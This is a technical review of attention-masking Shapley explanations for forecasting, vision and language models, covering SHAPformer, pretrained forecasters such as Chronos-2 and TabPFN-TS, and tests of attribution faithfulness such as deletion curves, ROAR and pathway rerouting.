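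Knowing the month helps mainly when no past load is visible. In the generator, the month shifts the load equally in both weeks, so a visible day from the first week already contains the shift. Even when no past load is visible, knowing the month reduces the squared error by at most about 0.005. Averaged over all training examples, the reduction is about 0.00004, while noise contributes 0.0025 to the squared error, so the model could ignore the month with almost no increase in average error.

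Drawing the masks differently would test this explanation. If the program chose the number of visible days uniformly from zero to seven, as Covert and colleagues did with image patches, all seven days would be visible in an eighth of the examples and all hidden in another eighth. If the month's credit then moved closer to the reference, the original masks were probably part of the problem.

Some coalitions also leave an attention step with nothing to attend to. In 64 of the 8,192 coalitions, every past day is hidden from the cross-attention. In 128, all six other variables are hidden, so the future tokens have no visible features. Hertel and colleagues don't say what the model computes in these cases, including the one coalition where everything is hidden. About 1 training example in 43 contains such a case, and dividing zero by zero would soon have ruined the training, so the program must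 handle these cases in some other way.

If it returns zero, the future tokens contain only their position encodings, and the model can learn to predict the average load. If it uses a large negative number instead of minus infinity, the attention step averages the hidden content, and the model could learn to use that leak. The synthetic results are evidence against a serious leak, because a leak would have lowered the credit given to the past load, and SHAPformer's value for the past load was close to the reference. A direct test would be to run the model on two different weeks with everything hidden. If nothing leaks, the two forecasts should be identical.

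### What it found in real forecasts

On the TransnetBW data, the past load was SHAPformer's most important input, followed by the weekday and the hour. Precipitation had almost no importance. Below about 15 °C in the daytime or 0 °C at night, lower temperatures raised the load forecast. In the price forecasts, the predicted price fell roughly in proportion to the wind speed, as one would expect in a market with many wind turbines.

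In one explanation, for a forecast starting on 1 December, the month raised the predicted load, although SHAPformer usually associates December with low demand. Hertel and colleagues think this happened because the past week's tokens still had the month set to November. If so, a contribution labelled "month" can combine the effects of the month being predicted and the month before it, because the group covers both the past week and the forecast week.

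PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP attributed much less of the plain Transformer's forecast to the past load and more to the hour and the weekday. Last week's load already contains the daily and weekly rhythm, so a model can forecast well from either the load or the calendar inputs. Hertel and colleagues consider both strategies reasonable. Because the two models may really differ in which inputs they rely on, we can't tell from the disagreement which method is more accurate.

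The explanations also varied between training runs. When Hertel and colleagues trained SHAPformer five times on the load data, the standard deviation of an input's importance averaged 1.60 percentage points, two to four times as much as with the other SHAP methods. The separately trained models may have relied on different inputs, or they may have responded differently to rare masks. Comparing their forecasts for the same coalitions would help distinguish these causes. Small differences in importance from a single trained model don't mean much.

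### Masking pretrained models without new training

Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, tried to get the same kind of explanation without training a model. They used Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, two pretrained models that can forecast a new series directly from its history. Both accept histories of different lengths and optional extra variables, called covariates. The researchers hid a group by leaving it out of the input, without changing the attention step.

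Chronos-2 is a Transformer that divides each variable's history into patches. The researchers hide the oldest values by shortening the history and more recent ones by marking them as missing. The model replaces missing values with zeros and adds a marker to distinguish them from measured zeros. The marker matters because zero is often informative. *TSHAP* (2025), a paper on explaining time-series models, reports that a classifier trained on 49 two-class datasets was more than 95% confident when classifying an all-zero series on 42 of them.

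TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as filling in a table. Each hour is a row, and the model predicts the missing loads from the rows where the load is known. Hiding past load means deleting rows, and hiding a covariate means deleting a column. "Fitting" the underlying model, TabPFN, only means storing the data (shapiq documentation, *Explaining TabPFN*), so the model can start afresh from a smaller table. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used this to estimate TabPFN's Shapley values without approximate retraining. Each run gives the forecast the model would make if it had never received the hidden data.

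The task was to predict TransnetBW's load for the next 24 hours. The researchers divided the past load into four windows and added three covariates, so each explanation required 128 runs. Those runs took 5 seconds with Chronos-2 and 367 seconds with TabPFN-TS.

With all inputs, Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 156.2 MW and TabPFN-TS 163.2 MW. A Transformer trained on 8.75 years of local data reached 150.2 MW, and one trained on a single year reached only 213.4 MW. All these models received reconstructions of the actual weather instead of weather forecasts, so their errors would be higher in practice. Hertel and colleagues found these shares of importance:

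| Group | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load more than four weeks old | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Load one to four weeks old | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load from the past week, except the last day | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load from the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Sundays and holidays | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Solar irradiance | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Hertel and colleagues conclude that recent load is important because a single day gets almost as much credit for Chronos-2's forecasts as everything older than four weeks. Redundancy could also explain this result, since each of the four windows shows the load's typical level and daily rhythm, and Shapley values divide credit for shared information equally. Leaving out each window in turn would show how much the forecast depends on information found only in that window.

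The effects of the covariates were plausible. Both models predicted less load on holidays and more when a cold day got colder. They also predicted more load when there was less sunshine than the day before, since rooftop solar panels then supply less power. The explanations also helped explain why Chronos-2 predicted too little load on 7 January 2025, the first working day after the Christmas period. The holiday marker raised the forecast, but the previous day's low load lowered it.

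Agreement with experts' expectations is weaker evidence than agreement with the known answers in the synthetic test. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues found in controlled experiments that TabPFN-TS picked up simple covariate effects better than Chronos-2, especially over short horizons. Chronos-2's slightly better accuracy on the TransnetBW data therefore doesn't show that it uses the weather and holidays better.

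The runs without any past load are the hardest to interpret. SHAPformer can learn the region's usual load during training, but a pretrained model given only the temperature has no information about whether the region uses 60 or 6,000 MW. When all inputs are hidden, Hertel and colleagues use the average load over roughly the previous year instead of a model prediction. They don't say how they handle the seven coalitions that contain covariates but no past load, where TabPFN-TS would have no known loads to learn from.

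The published plots rule out the serious problem of contributions calculated from near-zero predictions made without past load. Judging by the reported errors, the average load was about 6,200 MW, so with such predictions, revealing the temperature first would have lowered the output by about that amount. This comparison has a weight of one seventh, so it would have moved the temperature's contribution by almost 900 MW, but the plots show contributions within about 400 MW of zero. The researchers may have used the average load as the output for all seven coalitions that contain only covariates. Each covariate would then get no credit in the fifth of all orders in which it comes before all the past load, so its contribution could be too small.

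Hertel and colleagues measured accuracy with shorter histories and without covariates, which covers only 4 of the 128 coalitions, including the complete input. With one week of history, TabPFN-TS had an error of 549 MW, compared with 325.9 MW for a simple rule that copies the last day of the same type. Some of the importance assigned to older load may therefore reflect the model's difficulty with short histories. They published no accuracy figures for histories with gaps, such as those missing only the last day. The explanations for the test year already required a forecast for every coalition, so comparing those forecasts with the actual load would show which masks the models handle badly, without any further runs.

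## Testing whether the contributions are faithful

Contributions computed from masked runs describe one of three models: the original under masking, a copy fine-tuned on masked inputs, or a model trained with masks from the start. These models can respond differently to the same mask, so contributions that are right for one can be wrong for another. Any test therefore has to start by specifying which model to explain.

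### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose each patient's record has two entries for whether the patient takes warfarin, one in the doctor's list and one in the pharmacy's. The two entries always agree, and half of all patients take the drug. A model reads only the doctor's entry and returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a patient who takes warfarin, its output is 0.5 above the average output.

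*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to divide that 0.5. An explanation that is true to the model credits only the features the model uses, so the doctor's entry gets the full 0.5. An explanation that is true to the data credits every feature that carries the information, so the two entries share the 0.5.

The value function determines which of the two we get. If the hidden entry's replacement is drawn independently of the visible entry, showing only the pharmacy's entry leaves the expected output at 0.5, and that entry gets no credit. If the replacement has to fit the visible entry, the pharmacy's "yes" reveals the doctor's "yes" and raises the expected output to 1. The table adds the three kinds of masked model, assuming ideal training for the last two, where b is the original model's output when the doctor's entry is masked.

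| Source of the masked outputs | Doctor's entry | Pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that ignore the visible entry | 0.50 | 0 |
| Replacements that fit the visible entry | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Original model under hard masking | 1 − b | 0 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model trained with masks | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the original model is masked, the entry it doesn't use correctly gets a contribution of zero, but the contribution of the entry it does use depends on b, which training never constrained. If b happens to be 0.9, that contribution is only 0.1. The fine-tuned copy has a sensible baseline of 0.5, but masking it gives a nonzero contribution to the entry that the original doesn't use.

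The split also appears when the features only sometimes agree. If the entries agree for 90% of patients and both are "yes", the unused one still gets 0.2 and the used one 0.3. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar example and calls the credit for the unused feature misleading. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that such credit can also be useful, because it can expose a model that relies on a stand-in for a feature it was supposed to leave out, as in redlining, where a neighbourhood stands in for race.

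Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each. In the first, a model predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another in ranked order. Following the true-to-the-model ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. For a linear model this result is close to guaranteed, because the ranking is based on the effect of moving each feature to its average, and the test makes the same change.

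The second example used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The researchers fitted the response with LASSO, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The true-to-the-data ranking identified more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to those that LASSO had dropped.

### Can one model satisfy both?

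Hertel and colleagues claim that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. Random masking during training makes the model forecast from whichever correlated inputs remain, so it learns to use all of them. When an explanation divides credit among these inputs, it therefore reflects the model's own use of them.

Chen and colleagues found a simpler case of the same effect. When they replaced LASSO with Elastic Net, a form of regression that spreads weight over correlated features, even the true-to-the-model values reflected the correlations between genes. Training can therefore make the two kinds of explanation more similar.

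Whether SHAPformer's contributions are faithful depends on whether its behaviour on masked inputs counts as part of the model's behaviour. A model trained with masks has to use the pharmacy's entry when everything else is masked, so the 0.25 describes something the model does. But when both entries are visible, the model could use only the doctor's. Changing the pharmacy's entry in a complete record would then have no effect, and the 0.25 would describe only what the model does when the doctor's entry is masked.

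Hertel and colleagues cite SHAPformer's close match to the synthetic reference as support. That reference comes from the process that generated the data, so the match is evidence for the "data" half of the claim. They acknowledge that if a model learned different dependencies, a faithful explanation of it would differ from the reference. One could test the "model" half by changing the past load in complete inputs, leaving the calendar features unchanged, and comparing the effect on the forecast with the credit SHAPformer assigns to the past load.

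The result of such a test would not apply to a forecasting model trained without masks. The plain Transformer seemed to rely more on the calendar and less on past load than SHAPformer did, so a grid operator who already uses a plain Transformer can't explain it by training SHAPformer on the same data.

### Removing inputs in order of importance

Most tests of faithfulness remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and check whether the output changes. A deletion curve records the probability of a class as patches disappear, starting with the most important. An insertion curve records that probability as the patches are revealed in the same order, starting with none visible. The score is the area under the curve, so a good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

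If an image with four patches has a class probability of 0.95, and deleting the patches one by one in ranked order gives 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the deletion score is 0.33. A ranking that leaves the useful patches until last might give 0.94, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, for a score of 0.74.

These curves depend only on the order of the patches. To test the sizes of the contributions, researchers remove random sets of patches R and compute:

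correlation between Σ φᵢ over the patches in R and v(all) − v(all except R)

This test is called "faithfulness" when it uses sets of all sizes, although it measures something narrower than faithfulness in the general sense. Sensitivity-n is the same correlation for sets of a fixed size n.

Covert and colleagues used these tests to compare ViT Shapley with other methods on 1,000 photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class dataset. In the table, LRP passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, and RISE scores each patch by averaging the model's predictions over random masks that leave that patch visible.

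| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Correlation, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.140 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | – |

ViT Shapley has the best deletion score, ahead of LRP by much more than the margin of error of about 0.014. The gap is wider on X-rays, where ViT Shapley scores 0.307 and the next best method scores 0.537. On the photographs, insertion scores have little room to improve, because even a random order scores 0.951.

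The correlation test hardly separates the methods, probably because removing more patches usually lowers the probability of the correct class, and adding up more positive scores gives a larger sum. Any map of positive scores then does well, whichever patches it favours. The results for the incorrect classes fit this explanation. Removing patches tends to raise the probabilities of these classes, and the correlations for LRP and RISE flip to about −0.68, while ViT Shapley, which also gives negative scores, reaches 0.672. Giving every patch the same positive score would probably do about as well as LRP on the correct class.

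Sensitivity-n avoids this problem because every set has the same number of patches. ViT Shapley did best overall on that test, although leave-one-out did better at the largest set sizes.

### When one model defines and judges the explanation

The fine-tuned copy of the classifier supplied the value function from which ViT Shapley learned, and it also made the predictions in the insertion, deletion and correlation tests. ViT Shapley was therefore trained to summarise how the copy responds to attention masks, which is also what the tests measured. This gave it an advantage over RISE and leave-one-out, which computed their scores by blacking out pixels instead of masking attention.

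Covert and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 photographs and scored its estimates. Their deletion score was 0.589, even better than ViT Shapley's. This fits the idea that estimates score better on this test when they are closer to the copy's own Shapley values.

Testing the scores on the copy is appropriate if the aim is to explain the copy. The circularity matters when someone treats the scores as evidence about the original classifier, which was used neither to define the value function nor to run the tests.

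Covert and colleagues addressed the objection by training a separate classifier on masked images and true labels, independently of the original. They removed the top-ranked patches and measured how fast this classifier's accuracy fell. It again fell fastest with ViT Shapley's ranking, so the method's success doesn't depend on quirks of the copy.

However, the separate evaluator can only show which patches carry information about the correct class, which is a fact about the data. In pictures of tench, a kind of fish, ViT Shapley often highlighted the face of a man holding the fish. An evaluator trained on the same pictures could also learn to use the face as a shortcut. If the copy had learned this shortcut during fine-tuning but the original classifier had not, the evaluator would support an explanation that was wrong about the original.

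In another experiment, the classifier itself was trained with random masks, so no copy was needed. ViT Shapley had the best deletion score, 0.736, followed by RISE with 0.793. This experiment still uses one model to both define and evaluate the explanation, but that is also the model being explained, so the objection is much weaker.

The original classifier could also be used to test part of the ranking, since its predictions stayed fairly close to the full-image ones while less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Deleting only the top-ranked quarter and recording this classifier's output would test the ranking on the right model, but would leave the lower-ranked patches untested.

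### Retraining, and the shape of the hole

ROAR ("remove and retrain") is designed to keep unfamiliar inputs from distorting the test. The researcher computes an explanation for every image, blacks out the highest-ranked patches, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy on test images altered the same way. Since the new classifier has seen such gaps in training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

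The gaps can also carry information, though. Covert and colleagues computed each explanation for the image's true class, so the class helps determine which patches disappear. An extreme explanation method might always pick the top left corner for dogs and the bottom right corner for cats. The retrained classifier could then tell the animals apart perfectly from the position of the gap. A good explanation can also reveal the class, because removing exactly the patches that show a parachute leaves a parachute-shaped gap.

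This leak seems to have changed the ranking of the methods. ViT Shapley did the most damage as measured with the fine-tuned copy or the separate evaluator, but several other methods did more when Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier. When they retrained it without position encodings, which hid the shape of the hole, ViT Shapley again did the most damage as long as only a few patches were missing.

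Dropping the position encodings also prevents the classifier from using the layout of the visible patches, so the leak is not the only difference between the two retrained classifiers. Training a classifier on the masks alone would measure the leak directly, because any accuracy above chance would have to come from the shape and position of the holes.

ROAR also favours explanations that are true to the data. In the warfarin example, a true-to-the-model explanation ranks the doctor's entry first. Removing that entry and retraining would leave accuracy unchanged, because the new model would learn to use the pharmacy's entry instead. The explanation would fail the test even though it described the original model correctly.

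### Testing an unmodified language model

Lan and colleagues tested MACS, their attention-based method, on Llama 3.1-8B without retraining the model. They hid up to 20% of the tokens in a passage from all the other tokens and had the model answer again. They then compared the new answer with the original using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. They did this once hiding the most important tokens first and once hiding the least important first.

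| Method | Most important hidden first | Least important hidden first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.609 | 0.932 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |

The values are averages over masking levels, relative to the unmasked run. A random order gives a difference of about zero. The margin of error is about 0.02, so MACS and AttnLRP are too close to tell apart.

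Comparing the two orders is a useful control. Both hide the same number of tokens, so the damage common to all masks partly cancels out. The masks also covered only the passage and left the special tokens visible, which should keep the model's main attention sink in place. AtMan also works by editing attention but did worst, so the test doesn't simply favour methods that resemble it.

Hiding the tokens that AtMan ranked least important hurt the answer more than hiding those that the other methods ranked least important, so AtMan must have given low ranks to some tokens that the model needed. One possible cause is that the adapted code multiplies negative attention scores, which would amplify useful tokens instead of suppressing them.

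The 20% limit keeps the masked passages fairly close to ordinary text. But we can learn little from the results about Shapley values for the same model, because those depend on runs with most of the input hidden.

### The same output by another route

A masked input can produce the right output for the wrong reason. Zhang and McMillan (2025) showed this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* by searching for the masks with the highest insertion scores. On ImageNet photographs, they tested two convolutional networks. Their optimised masks scored 0.729 with VGG16, compared with 0.487 for the best established method, and 0.849 with ResNet50, compared with 0.566.

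To see how the networks arrived at these outputs, Zhang and McMillan first identified the internal channels that supported the prediction on the complete image. They switched off channels one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the predicted class, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The optimised masks kept 79% of their score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the established methods in the main comparison kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score.

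So the optimised masks triggered the prediction in another way, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. Even when the same search started from a black image, it made the network predict a requested class in 93 to 100% of cases, depending on the network. The image contained nothing to recognise, so the pattern of the mask must have supplied the evidence.

The results are less clear for DeiT-Small, a vision Transformer. The black-image search succeeded in 99.5% of cases, and the optimised masks again had by far the highest insertion score. But when Zhang and McMillan hid the patches that supported the original prediction, the masks kept 45% of their score, about the same as AttnLRP (47%). The internal test that worked on convolutional networks therefore couldn't distinguish between the methods on the Transformer.

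All of these experiments blend pixels with a reference colour instead of masking attention. Rerouting may be harder with attention masks, because they can only choose which real patches remain, while blending can draw patterns in the image. This kind of exploit is also less likely with Shapley values than with a mask learned by gradient descent, because Shapley values average over coalitions that weren't chosen for high output.

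Zhang and McMillan largely prevented rerouting by blocking optimisation steps that moved internal activations further from their values on the complete image. On DeiT-Small, this cut the black-image success rate to 0.1% and the insertion score from 0.844 to 0.609. They warn that their internal measures can be used to rank methods but not to show that any one method is faithful, since every masked input changes the internal state to some extent and nobody knows how much change is too much.

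### Counting only what the model was trained on

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a stricter definition. For them, an attribution is faithful only if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the measured effects of a stated set of interventions, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included those interventions, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

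The tests described so far mostly measure agreement. Validity should be tested too, because agreement can be perfect even when the masked runs are meaningless. Suppose a model confidently answers "yes" whenever it sees only the sentence about the doubled dose. A deletion test on the same model will confirm that this sentence strongly affects the answer, but both the score and the test depend on the model's response to masked input it was never trained to handle. Madsen and colleagues make the same argument against methods that replace tokens with zeros or random text.

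Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for hidden tokens because it is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in tokens that a mask token has replaced, so gaps are a normal part of its input. They report benchmark results within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers work for Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, so the definition suits their product, but the argument for validity doesn't depend on that.

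The obvious objection is that the definition excludes most deployed models. An ordinary chatbot learned to predict the next token from complete text, so under this definition no explanation based on masking the middle of its prompt can count as faithful, even if it predicts the chatbot's behaviour well. Madsen and colleagues say that fine-tuning can also meet their conditions, with weaker guarantees. But fine-tuning produces a different model, and Sridhar and colleagues point out that customers who can use a model only through a company's interface can't retrain it.

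A yes-or-no condition also ignores how unfamiliar an intervention is. Hiding the first paragraph of a prompt leaves something close to ordinary text, while hiding every second word doesn't. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure faithfulness in degrees fits this better. Training on masks doesn't guarantee validity either, since some of the masks that SHAPformer's explanations depend on were rare in its training. Measuring validity for each kind of mask is more useful than passing or failing a model as a whole.

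In the earlier example with three sentences, Shapley values mispredict the effect of hiding one warfarin sentence, and leave-one-out mispredicts the effect of hiding both. No set of three scores can predict all these effects accurately. Each warfarin sentence would need a score near 0, but the two scores would also need to add up to 8, so at least one prediction must be off by 2.67 or more. A claim that scores agree with measured effects therefore means little without a list of the interventions tested and the size of error allowed.

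### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that studies should state theirs, including what it means for a feature to be absent. For explanations based on masked attention, the failures above suggest these checks:

| What to report | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Which model produced the masked runs, and how its outputs compare with the deployed model's on complete and lightly masked inputs | A fine-tuned copy credits an entry that the original ignores |
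| The output with everything hidden, and how often the model predicts each class at each level of masking | An arbitrary baseline shrinks the contribution of the only feature in use |
| Insertion and deletion scores next to those of a random order, and correlations next to those of equal scores | A correlation of 0.70 that mostly reflects how many patches are missing |
| Results from a second judge, with a statement of whether it tests the model or the data | One classifier defines the explanation and then confirms it |
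| For retraining tests, the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the masks | The shape of the hole gives away the class |
| For optimised masks, the result of the same search on a blank input | The mask itself triggers the prediction |
| The largest gap between predicted and measured effects on coalitions that played no part in computing the scores | Redundant groups that no single list of scores can describe |
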